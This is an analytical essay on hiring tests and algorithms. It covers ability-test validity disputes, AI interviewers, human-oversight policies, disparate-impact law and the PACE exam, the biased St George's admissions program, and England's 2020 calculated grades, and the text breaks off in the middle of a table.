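A company can leave every hiring decision to people and still change the outcome by using software to collect the evidence. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with a recruitment firm, in which 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the decisions, using the interview and a standardised test. Job offers rose by 12% when the AI conducted the interview, contrary to what professional recruiters had predicted. The experiment varied the interviewer but not the test, so it does not show how much weight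 the recruiters gave to test scores.

In Khaleej Times' *UAE employers rethink hiring* (2026), the recruiter Nickie Wilson warns that automated shortlisting may favour the applicants who are best at using AI to present themselves. She offers an opinion without data, but a trial may soon provide some. In *AI Integration in Hiring*, Ali et al. (2026) plan to have an AI tool assess some applicants' CVs before recruiters make the final review, and to measure whether this changes who gets chosen and how well they work.

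### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that they all rely on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, and that research gives little reason to believe people can do this. He also thought the policies could do harm. An agency may adopt a flawed tool because a human check makes it seem safe, and when the tool fails, the blame can fall on a front-line official who had little chance of catching the error.

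The bail results mostly support Green. Nine in ten judges made the decisions less accurate, yet a policy that only gave them the power to override would have counted as oversight. The remaining judges show that people can sometimes do what the policies ask, though the city had no reliable way of identifying those judges. The Danish recruiters also improved on the program's list by making the results fairer.

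Virginia's judges were not trying to correct forecasts when they spared young defendants, so their overrides are little evidence of how well they catch errors. Oversight may be more useful when an official has to weigh something the score leaves out, such as blame, than when she tries to predict better. Someone would still have to check how she uses that freedom, because Virginia's judges showed mercy so unevenly.

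Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its staff can oversee it properly, and submit both to public review. The freight company has no such duty, but it could collect the evidence fairly cheaply. It could hide the test score from managers in a random tenth of the files to learn how much the score affects their decisions. It could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants from the part of the list that managers never reach, to find out whether they are missing people they would want to hire because of the ranking.

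## How well ability scores predict job performance

Whether a manager should follow a test score depends partly on how well it predicts job performance. For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between ability scores and job performance was 0.51, which the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998 in a summary of 85 years of research on hiring. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cut the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which covers only studies from this century, estimated it at 0.22. Much of the dispute is about how much researchers should adjust the correlations they observe.

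### Why researchers adjust the correlation

An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. Suppose applicants' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.50 with performance, and the company hires everyone who scores in the top half. Among the people hired, the standard deviation is only 9 points because the low scorers are gone, and the correlation drops to about 0.33. This lower correlation understates how well the test predicts performance among all applicants, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

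To undo it, a researcher divides the applicants' standard deviation by that of the people hired. The result, U, is 15 / 9 = 1.67 here, and the usual formula is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)),

which brings 0.33 back to 0.50.

The restriction is much milder if the company hired people in some other way and tested them later. Suppose it hired the 30% of applicants with the best interview ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.50 with test scores. By Sackett and colleagues' calculations, the standard deviation of test scores would fall only from 15 points to 13.5, so the correction would raise the correlation between test scores and job performance by about a tenth.

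Researchers also correct for errors in the performance ratings, a step most specialists accept. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52 to 0.60. This noise makes the test look less predictive than it is, so researchers divide the observed correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, this raises the correlation by 29%.

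Schmidt and Hunter took their 0.51 from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, or GATB, which the US Employment Service used to match jobseekers with work. In jobs of medium complexity, the observed correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Correcting for errors in the ratings raised it to 0.36, and Hunter's correction for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

### The dispute over the correction

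Hunter did not know how widely scores varied among the applicants for each job, so he used the standard deviation of the workers from all the jobs pooled together. The standard deviation within a single job was on average 0.67 of that, which made U about 1.5.

Sackett and colleagues find such a large restriction implausible. About 80% of the GATB studies tested people who already had the jobs, and in the others the employers never saw the scores. To narrow the range that much, almost all employers would have had to select on another test that correlated at least 0.90 with the GATB and accept only a small fraction of applicants. In 264 later GATB studies with the same design, the ratio was 0.94 instead of 0.67. Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction for range restriction and kept the one for errors in the ratings. They did the same with two reviews of European and British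 studies, which had applied the restriction measured in a minority of studies to all of them.

| Studies | Observed correlation | Earlier corrected estimate | Sackett and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older GATB studies, medium-complexity jobs | 0.28 | 0.51 | not used |
| Older GATB studies, all jobs | 0.25 | – | 0.32 |
| Later GATB studies | 0.21 | – | 0.27 |
| European review | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
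| British review | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Average, weighted by sample size | – | – | 0.31 |

Without the range correction, the best-known figure falls from 0.51 to 0.36. The further drop to 0.31 comes from including jobs at every level of complexity and adding the other studies. Sackett and colleagues accept that 0.31 may be a little too low, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. They also acknowledge that they used the old methods themselves and taught them to students.

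Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates". They object that Sackett and colleagues estimated how much range restriction to expect without analysing the standard deviations in the GATB manual, which on a quick check seem to confirm Hunter's figure. Scores can bunch together for many reasons besides hiring. Weak workers lose their jobs, strong ones get promoted, and people gradually move into work that suits them. Some employers also validate a test on staff they hired using it.

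*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) adds that an earlier review of clerical jobs found almost the same observed correlation in studies of applicants (0.23) as in studies of existing staff (0.21). If range restriction were much stronger in one kind of study, its correlations should have been lower. In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le had even argued that previous analyses underestimated the correlation between ability and performance by about 25%, because they treated indirect restriction as direct.

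These replies show that the range can narrow even when nobody selects on the test, but they do not explain why it narrowed so much. Cucina and Hayes found that most of the GATB jobs were entry-level and that only 4% of the studies involved jobs requiring a degree. They also doubt that workers sort themselves by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly. This makes Hunter's 0.67 harder to understand, and they concede that nobody has a solid explanation for it.

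The right correction also depends on who is using the test. Cucina and Hayes point out that the GATB helped careers advisers guide unemployed people who might go into almost any job, so the whole workforce was a sensible comparison group. The freight company chooses among people who want to be dispatchers, so it needs to know how well the test works in that group. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) write that using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools can cause overcorrection.

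As a compromise, Ones and Viswesvaran propose reducing Hunter's workforce figure by 10% and then correcting as before, because applicants for a particular job vary on average only about 10% less than the whole workforce. With the formula above, this turns 0.36 into about 0.46. Using the ratio of 0.94 from the later GATB studies would give only 0.38. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether 0.67 or 0.94 better describes the workers in the old studies.

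### Newer studies and better measures of performance

Corrections cannot account for all of the decline. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people and found a correlation of 0.16 before any corrections, compared with 0.25 in the older GATB studies. The correlation rose to 0.22 after every study was corrected for errors in the performance measure and the studies of applicants were also corrected for range restriction. Results also varied between settings by more than chance would explain. If the true values follow a bell curve, about 80% of them lie between 0.08 and 0.36, so a test might be nearly useless for one job and quite helpful for another.

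Dolan (2026), in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*, reports on a larger synthesis with a similar result. The paper, published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, combined more than 200 contemporary samples covering over 109,000 workers. It found that the predictive power of ability tests was less than half the historical benchmark. If that benchmark is 0.51, the new figure is below 0.26. The two syntheses may share many samples, in which case the newer one is only partly independent confirmation.

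Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the recent literature is unrepresentative. Most specialists considered the question settled by 2000, so the studies published since then may have been mainly those with surprising results or those promoting a new kind of test. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how many ordinary studies are missing. Like Cucina and Hayes, they also find it odd that validity would fall as work becomes more complex, because ability has tended to predict performance best in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues have suggested that validity fell because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and dealing with people now counts for more.

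A stronger objection from Cucina and Hayes concerns supervisors' ratings. A supervisor may rarely see someone work, or may reward a pleasant manner. In Project A, a large US Army study, ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.63 with soldiers' technical proficiency. In other studies that Hunter collected, the correlations were 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work.

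The high figures also call for some caution. The Army's proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, so part of the 0.63 comes from one test predicting another. Sackett and colleagues also object that a hands-on test shows how well people can perform when they try their hardest, which may differ from what they do on an ordinary shift. Cucina and Hayes reply that temperament also predicted the Army's proficiency measures, with correlations of about 0.25, so the results probably did not reflect maximum effort alone. For the freight company, the evidence suggests that a reasoning test would better predict whether Dana could master the routing system than how her boss would rate her after a year.

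With the lower estimate, ability tests also lost their place as the best predictor of job performance. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed standards, came first in Sackett and colleagues' revised ranking. An article from SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, quotes Sackett calling the revision "the most important paper of my career". *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) had claimed that ability predicts performance within an occupation better than any other trait, and better than job experience. Lubinski quotes the 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which calls ability "by far the best single predictor of important outcomes", but those outcomes include more than job performance.

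Test sellers also disagree. Test Partnership's *Cognitive Ability Tests* still calls these tests the single best predictor of job performance. SHL tells employers not to use them as "a blunt sifting tool for high-volume roles", especially entry-level ones. The freight company uses its test in exactly this way. SHL's advice deserves some weight because it could reduce the firm's own sales. Among researchers, six defenders of the tests, including Ones, Viswesvaran, Cucina and Hayes, restated their case in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

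### What the correlations mean for employers and applicants

If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that someone who scores above the median will also perform above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

with the angle in radians. The same formula gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will do the job better. For a large employer, suppose that 10,000 people apply and the 2,000 with the highest scores get jobs. "Top half" in the table means the half of all applicants who would do the job best.

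| Validity coefficient | Chance that an above-median scorer performs above the median | Top-half performers among the 2,000 hired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.22 | 57% | about 1,250 |
| 0.31 | 60% | about 1,350 |
| 0.51 | 67% | about 1,580 |

Even at a validity of 0.22, the employer gets about 250 more good workers than it would by hiring at random. If each test costs $10, testing everyone costs $100,000, or about $400 for each additional good worker, which is cheap if a bad hire costs thousands. But an employer that has to hire nearly everyone who applies gains almost nothing from testing, however valid the test.

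Few employers would otherwise choose staff at random, however. If the company already gives every applicant a structured interview, the test will add less than the table suggests, because applicants who do well in the interview also tend to do somewhat better on the test. Job knowledge tests overlap with ability even more. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between the two, and note that an employer who replaces the ability test with a knowledge test is still unknowingly testing ability.

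The difference between two nearby scores is much less informative. Dana missed the freight company's cut-off by three points. At a validity of 0.22, that lowers her expected performance by

0.22 × (3 / 15) = 0.044 standard deviations.

If the applicants' scores have the usual average of 100 and standard deviation of 15, Dana has about a 54% chance of being in the top half for performance, and someone who scores 110 has a 56% chance. If the company chooses a person with 110 over Dana on the test alone, it will pick the better worker about 51 times in 100. Even if the correlation were 0.51, it would be right only about 53 times in 100. The dispute among psychologists hardly affects Dana's comparison with the person just above the line, though it matters a good deal for the company's overall results.

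About 100 of the 400 applicants reach the cut-off. Of the 200 who would be in the top half at the job, about 138 fail if the test's validity is 0.22, and about 123 fail if it is 0.51. Even with a perfect test, 100 of them would fail, since only 100 people can pass. Most good applicants who fail therefore miss out because there are too few interviews, and a better test would help only some of them. Dana can reasonably object if the company tells her that her score shows she is unsuited to the work.

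### Scores from games, recorded interviews and language models

None of these estimates can be assumed to apply to inferred scores. Sackett and colleagues note that the studies behind their figures predate game-based tests. In 2023, Ones and Viswesvaran called the evidence for games and gamified assessments "sparse" and said there was no empirical support for judging applicants by their faces. They were defending the older tests, and warned that low estimates of those tests' validity would push employers towards these newer products.

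A seller might offer evidence that its game agrees with an established ability test. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.70 and the ability test has a validity of 0.31. If the game predicts performance only because it measures the same ability, its validity will be

0.70 × 0.31 ≈ 0.22.

But game scores could also reflect other things, such as practice with video games or quick reactions, which might help or hurt at work. Given only the two correlations, the game's validity could be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.90. A study that only correlates the game with an ability test therefore cannot show how well the game predicts performance.

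The seller needs to score a group of applicants, leave the scores out of the hiring decision, and later compare the scores with the job performance of those hired. If the scores come from a model trained on one group's records, the seller needs to do this check on a new group, because some of the patterns the model found in the first group will be due to chance.

Range restriction may also be more severe in these studies than in the old ones. Sackett and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly try new game-based tests on staff whom employers selected with a traditional ability test. If the two tests measure nearly the same thing, employers will already have screened out the people who would score low on the game, and a large upward correction may be justified. An employer should therefore ask a seller for both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, and for the size of the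 applicant pool used for the correction.

The Bavarian journalists' digital bookshelf shows that irrelevant details can raise the score of a recorded interview. The field experiment with AI interviewers does not validate machine scoring either, because human recruiters made the decisions. In Khaleej Times, Aws Ismail, co-founder of Onyx AI Solutions, says that his company's AI interviews include follow-up questions and evaluate the answers against the job's requirements, but this description gives no evidence of how well the scores predict performance.

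The developer of a language model that marks CVs or interview answers may update it. If the new version weighs the same answer differently, a validity coefficient measured on the old version no longer applies to the scores applicants receive. The employer can keep a fixed set of old answers, score them again after each update and check whether the ranking has changed. If it has, the employer needs to compare the new scores with job performance.

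### Tests that applicants take with AI help

Applicants can use AI too. In a US survey reported by Khaleej Times in October 2026, 60% of hiring professionals said that AI was making it harder to assess candidates' real abilities. The article is mostly about CVs and interviews, but the recruiter Nickie Wilson notes that applicants can also get AI help with practical assignments. They can do the same on an unsupervised reasoning test by copying the questions into a chatbot.

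Employers can learn little about this problem from the older validity studies. In the GATB studies, employers did not use the scores for hiring, so test-takers had little reason to cheat, while applicants for the freight company's 20 posts have much more.

Suppose that 40 of the company's 400 applicants use a language model on the test and all of them score above 115. The company can interview only 100 people, so 60 places remain for the other 360 applicants, and the cut-off has to rise from 110 to about 115. About 30 people who would have earned an interview now miss out. An applicant who honestly scored 112 is rejected and can't tell from the rejection what happened. The test also predicts job performance less well, because those 40 scores partly reflect the software.

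Some employers may want applicants who are skilled with AI. According to Khaleej Times, the share of employers still working out how to assess this skill rose from 16% in 2025 to 32% in 2026. If dispatchers will use a language model at work, the company could give every applicant the same model and a task that resembles the job. But this would be a new test, and the company could not use the old reasoning test's validity to support it.

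A company that wants to measure unaided reasoning can retest the people who pass, under supervision, before it offers them a job. Ismail recommends live questioning instead, saying that applicants "can't use [AI] to fake" a skill "in a live conversation", though he sells AI interviews. With a standard error of three points, the difference between a person's scores on two honest attempts has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, and people the company picked for their high scores will on average do slightly worse the second time. A fall from 118 to 112 therefore doesn't prove cheating, but a fall from 130 to 95 would be hard to explain by chance. Retesting also doesn't help the honest applicant who was rejected with a score of 112, unless the company goes back to the people it rejected.

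## Cut-offs, group differences and discrimination law

Whoever sets a test's cut-off also determines how many people from each group pass. If two groups have different average scores, an employer can make their pass rates nearly equal or very unequal by moving the cut-off. Since 1971, US law has treated very unequal pass rates as possible discrimination, even where nobody intended it. The federal government largely stopped enforcing that part of the law in 2025, though Congress has not repealed it.

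### One test at three cut-offs

In an invented example, two groups of applicants, A and B, have scores that follow bell curves of the same width. Group A averages 100 and Group B averages 92.5, half a standard deviation lower. The arithmetic is the same whether the gap comes from schooling, the choice of questions or anything else.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's pass rate ÷ A's | B's failure rate ÷ A's |
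|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 85 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 | 1.94 |

Only the cut-off, which a person chose, changes from one row to the next; everyone's answers stay the same. The gap between the averages is 7.5 points in every row, but it has a larger effect on the ratio of pass rates when the cut-off is high, because only the upper end of each curve passes. At the freight company's cut-off of 110, about 25% of Group A and 12% of Group B would pass, a ratio of 0.48.

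Federal agencies assess such ratios with a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. Under this four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the example, the cut-offs of 115 and 100 fall short of that standard and the cut-off of 85 just meets it. The ratio drops below 0.80 at a cut-off of about 87. Two employers with the same test and the same applicants could therefore differ in whether they meet the standard, because the one with more posts to fill would use a lower cut-off.

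The last column of the table shows that the size of the group difference depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. At a cut-off of 85, members of Group B fail almost twice as often as members of Group A, yet the cut-off satisfies the guideline. At 115, the failure rates are nearly equal, but the cut-off falls far short of the guideline. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in how agencies defined it and how people use it.

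Lowering the cut-off reduces the average performance of recruits if the test predicts performance at all. Suppose the validity coefficient is 0.31, equal numbers of people apply from each group, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Recruits picked at random from applicants scoring above 85 would then perform, on average, about a third of a standard deviation worse than recruits picked at random from those scoring above 110. A good structured interview could make up some of the difference.

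A high cut-off has a cost too, and it falls mainly on Group B. On the same assumptions, the gap in scores predicts a much smaller gap in performance:

0.31 × 0.5 = 0.155 standard deviations.

If the employer could see how well everyone would do the job, and hired everyone who would perform as well as the top 15.9% of Group A, it would hire 12.4% of Group B. The ratio of Group B's hiring rate to Group A's would be 0.78, compared with 0.42 using the test. So a test can predict performance equally well for both groups and still exclude a far larger share of Group B than real differences in performance would justify. A defender of the test can correctly answer that two people who both score 115 have the same expected performance and that the employer treats them alike. Better statistics will not settle this disagreement, because it is about which kind of equal treatment employers owe.

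### *Griggs* and the duty to justify a test

Before the Civil Rights Act, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina kept its Black employees in the Labor department. In 1955 it began to require a high-school diploma from new hires in every other department, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. When the act took effect in 1965, the company extended the diploma rule to transfers out of Labor. Later that year it let employees without a diploma transfer if they scored well enough on the Wonderlic, a test of general mental ability, and on a test of mechanical comprehension. Paretti (2025) reports in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* that white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet the requirements.

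Willie Griggs and other Black employees sued Duke Power under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. An appeals court allowed the company's diploma and test requirements because it saw no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the employees in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Chief Justice Warren Burger called diplomas and tests "useful servants" that must not become "masters of reality". He held that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives, and that an employer must show a real connection between such a requirement and the job. Neither the diploma nor the tests were significantly related to success in the jobs at Duke Power.

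Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. It arises when a rule is neutral on its face but excludes one protected group more than another. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, after the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Suppose Dana belongs to Group B and sues the freight company. She must first prove that a particular practice, the test with its cut-off of 110, causes the difference in pass rates. The company must then prove that the test is related to the job she applied for and "consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, Dana can still win by showing that the company refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, such as a sample of dispatching work.

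The ratio of 0.48 would therefore be grounds for a case but would not decide it. Evidence that scores predict performance would help the company defend the test, but would help much less to justify a cut-off of 110 rather than 105, because expected performance rises gradually with the score, without a jump at 110.

Employers can also break the law by reacting to the ratio. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact suit. An employer faces less legal risk if it studies a test's relevance and likely effects before anyone's promotion depends on the results.

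### The rise and fall of PACE

The federal government faced the same conflict over its own exam. In 1974 it introduced the Professional and Administrative Career Examination, or PACE, a written test of cognitive and other skills for entry into 118 kinds of job. Black and Hispanic applicants sued in 1979, alleging disparate impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring, denied breaking the law and defended the exam for two years, then signed a settlement in January 1981, eleven days before a new president took office.

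The settlement, known as the Luevano consent decree after the applicant Angel Luevano, required OPM to give up PACE and find a replacement that did not have an adverse impact on Black or Hispanic applicants. The decree counted an impact as adverse if the difference in appointment rates was statistically significant or if the Black or Hispanic rate was below 80% of the white rate. Either condition was enough, and one can be met without the other. If an agency appoints five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the Black rate is 60% of the white rate, but chance could easily explain the difference. If it appoints 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, the Black rate is 90% of the white rate, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

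The Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025), which argues for ending the decree, describes what followed. In the first decade OPM developed six new exams. Its studies found that all had good validity, but the most valid had the greatest adverse impact. In 1990 OPM tried again with Administrative Careers With America (ACWA), which combined a reasoning test with questions about the applicant's background. Agencies found the exam slow and cumbersome, feared another lawsuit, and rarely used it after the mid-1990s. Some turned to a 156-question ACWA form on which applicants rated themselves, with no test of ability.

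The decree had also created two ways around the exam. Agencies could directly hire graduates with a grade average of at least 3.5 or a place in the top tenth of their class, and they could give preference to people who spoke Spanish or knew Hispanic culture. The first route still relied on a score with a cut-off, in this case grades, and it mainly brought in white women and did little for the applicants it was supposed to help.

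In the government's view, a good test was abandoned to meet a racial target. OPM had called PACE the most thoroughly researched exam in the history of the civil service, and had found that people who did well on it also did better at work. The Justice Department argued that the decree sorted applicants by race, protected only two groups, and set conditions that no useful exam could meet. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), adds in *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time* that without strong tests, agencies too often hired people for their connections, their degrees or their own account of their abilities. If he is right, giving up the score did not bring back careful human judgement.

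The civil-rights case against PACE rests on other facts in the same record. OPM had compared PACE scores with job performance for only four of the 118 kinds of job. For the rest, it relied on a more general study of whether the exam measured abilities the jobs required. The Uniform Guidelines accept studies of that type, but a rejected applicant could reasonably ask for better evidence about the job she wanted. Axios' *Trump admin rescinds Carter‑era DEI mandates for federal hiring* notes that the lawsuit sought a remedy for decades of discrimination against Black and Hispanic applicants. Supporters of the civil-rights case think an exam that shuts out most of a group must be justified for each job, and they see the failure of its replacements as a reason to look for better ones.

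No court decided between these views. In March 2025 the government asked a judge to end the decree as unconstitutional and unworkable. The plaintiffs then agreed that it had expired by its own terms. On 1 August 2025 the judge dismissed the case and denied the government's motion as moot (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Luevano v. Ezell*). Kupor (2025) wrote in *Building Momentum Through Legal Wins* that the law had "deemed" PACE's impact unlawful. But OPM had settled without admitting anything, and no judge had ruled on the point. In February 2026 Kupor announced the retirement of ACWA, which he called a watered-down PACE that had never led managers to good candidates.

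### The federal retreat since 2025

Meanwhile, in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to close almost all complaints based on disparate impact alone by the end of that September, according to an internal memo that Paretti describes. The people who had complained could still sue.

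*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued in June, is the fullest statement of the legal argument. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will be tempted to hire by race to even out their results, and that the Constitution forbids the government to pressure anyone into doing that. It concludes that unequal results should lead to liability only where they point to probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that its test is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests are related to the job.

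On that reading, even Duke Power's Wonderlic test would start with a presumption in its favour. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Burger compared a neutral test to offering milk to a stork and a fox, which is worth little to an animal that cannot drink from the vessel. The government's lawyers reply that whoever made that offer knew one animal would go thirsty. But the justices accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the company, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower reading.

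The presumption also overstates the evidence, because the validity of ability tests varies so much between jobs. The complaint about paperwork is stronger. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items for documenting a study that compares scores with performance, and a small employer may not be able to run a meaningful study at all. If the freight company tested its 20 new dispatchers and found a correlation of 0.31, the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.66. A firm of that size would have to rely on larger studies of similar jobs.

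In July 2026 OPM (2026) removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, but still required selection methods to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House office that reviews regulations a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the EEOC's own version of the Guidelines (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The agency projected in its agenda that the rule would take effect in January 2027. On 28 October its commissioners voted 2–1 to drop their guidance on criminal records, which had encouraged employers to consider applicants' circumstances before rejecting them (Duane Morris, *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote*, 2026).

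The 1991 statute remains in force, so rejected applicants can still sue, as some have done in *Mobley v. Workday* over hiring software. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind judges. Some states have recently strengthened such claims under their own laws, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A national employer may therefore have to justify its cut-off in one state even when federal officials do not challenge it.

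### AI interviewers in federal hiring

Once the decree ended, OPM could test applicants again, and it also turned to software. In early September 2026, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that AI agents would interview applicants to the Tech Force, a programme that recruits technology specialists from private companies for two years. The agents, on the CodeSignal platform, were to ask everyone standardised questions, record the answers and summarise them for hiring managers to evaluate. In March, the programme had screened applicants in three phases, after which agencies could choose to hold their own interviews, Kupor told Federal News Network (2026).

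An interview of this kind is not an ability test, and CBS News's description of the plan did not mention a score. Standard questions should make the interviews easier to compare. But a manager who reads only the summary will miss whatever the software leaves out, and those omissions could work against people with a particular accent or way of speaking. OPM's guidance of August 2026 lets agencies use AI to screen and rank applicants but requires officials to review the evidence independently, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Could Screen And Rank Federal Job Applicants Under New OPM Guidance* (2026). For an AI interview, that would presumably mean listening to at least some of the recordings.

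### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London learned that software can be consistently wrong. The school received about 2,500 applications a year, and its assessors rejected three-quarters of them on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, studied how he and his colleagues chose and wrote a program to imitate them. The program scored written applications rather than testing intelligence, so its results were inferred scores. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to treat applicants more consistently.

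In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade that year's applicants. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that they agreed in 90–95% of cases, which the administrators took as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 the program was screening every application. But the comparison showed only that the program's grades matched the assessors', not that either picked the applicants who would make the best doctors or picked fairly.

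Some staff later noticed the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and found that the program gave weight to names and places of birth. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions and made only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the British body that dealt with racial discrimination. Its investigators found that an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and that women lost three points on average. These deductions may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

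Like the formulas Dawes studied, Franglen's program was built from experts' past judgements. It kept the assessors' shared prejudice but removed their inconsistency. Without the program, an assessor who disliked foreign names might at least have been more generous on some days, or had a colleague who disagreed with him. The program also gave the prejudice more authority, because many staff regarded the machine as beyond question.

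The program did make the discrimination easier to prove. British universities discriminated widely at the time, and St George's got caught because investigators could read its rules in the code. A language model that summarises interviews has no list of points for names that investigators could read. To find a similar pattern, they would have to compare results for different groups, which requires records. A separate EEOC proposal, which the agency had not yet opened for public comment in October 2026, would end the Uniform Guidelines' requirement that employers keep data for analysing their selection methods by race, sex and ethnicity.

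## Tests and teachers' judgement in schools

The program at St George's copied the decisions of the people it replaced. In schools, the choice is more often between the result of a test or formula and the judgement of a teacher who has known the pupil for a year or more and may disagree with that result. England, a Florida school district and the Netherlands have each changed how much weight the two receive for whole year groups, with very different results. Only the Florida district used IQ scores. The Dutch test covers language and arithmetic, and England used a statistical rule because pupils could not sit exams.

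### England's calculated grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included A-levels, the subject exams that English students take at 18 and that universities use to choose among applicants. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains how the regulator produced grades without exams. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got, and ranked the students.

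Taken together, the teachers' grades were implausibly high. Teachers would have given an A* to 13.9% of entries, up from 7.7% in 2019, and an A or better to 37.7%, up from 25.2%. On average, their grades were about half a grade above the 2019 results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Each prediction may have been reasonable, but every year some students have a bad day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with cautious teachers stood to lose out. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers compare students more accurately than they predict grades.

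The model therefore kept the teachers' rankings but usually replaced their grades. For an invented history class of 20 students, the exam boards would first have looked up the results of the school's history students over the previous three years. Of those 60 students, none got an A* and six (10%) got an A.

The boards then allowed for the chance that this year's class was stronger or weaker. They sorted students across the country into ten bands by their average results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, and worked out what share of each band had gone on to get each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 36% of students in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. From these shares the boards could forecast the results of a typical school with the same students. They made one forecast for the past students and one for the current class, and used the difference to adjust the school's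 record:

forecast for the class = past results + match rate × (typical results for this class − typical results for past students)

The match rate is the share of this year's class whose GCSE results the boards could find, or the same share for past students, whichever is lower. If they found results for 18 of this year's 20 students and 57 of the 60 past students, the match rate is 18/20, or 0.90. The forecast for A* is then 0 + 0.90 × (6 − 4) = 1.8%.

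| | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above | D or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
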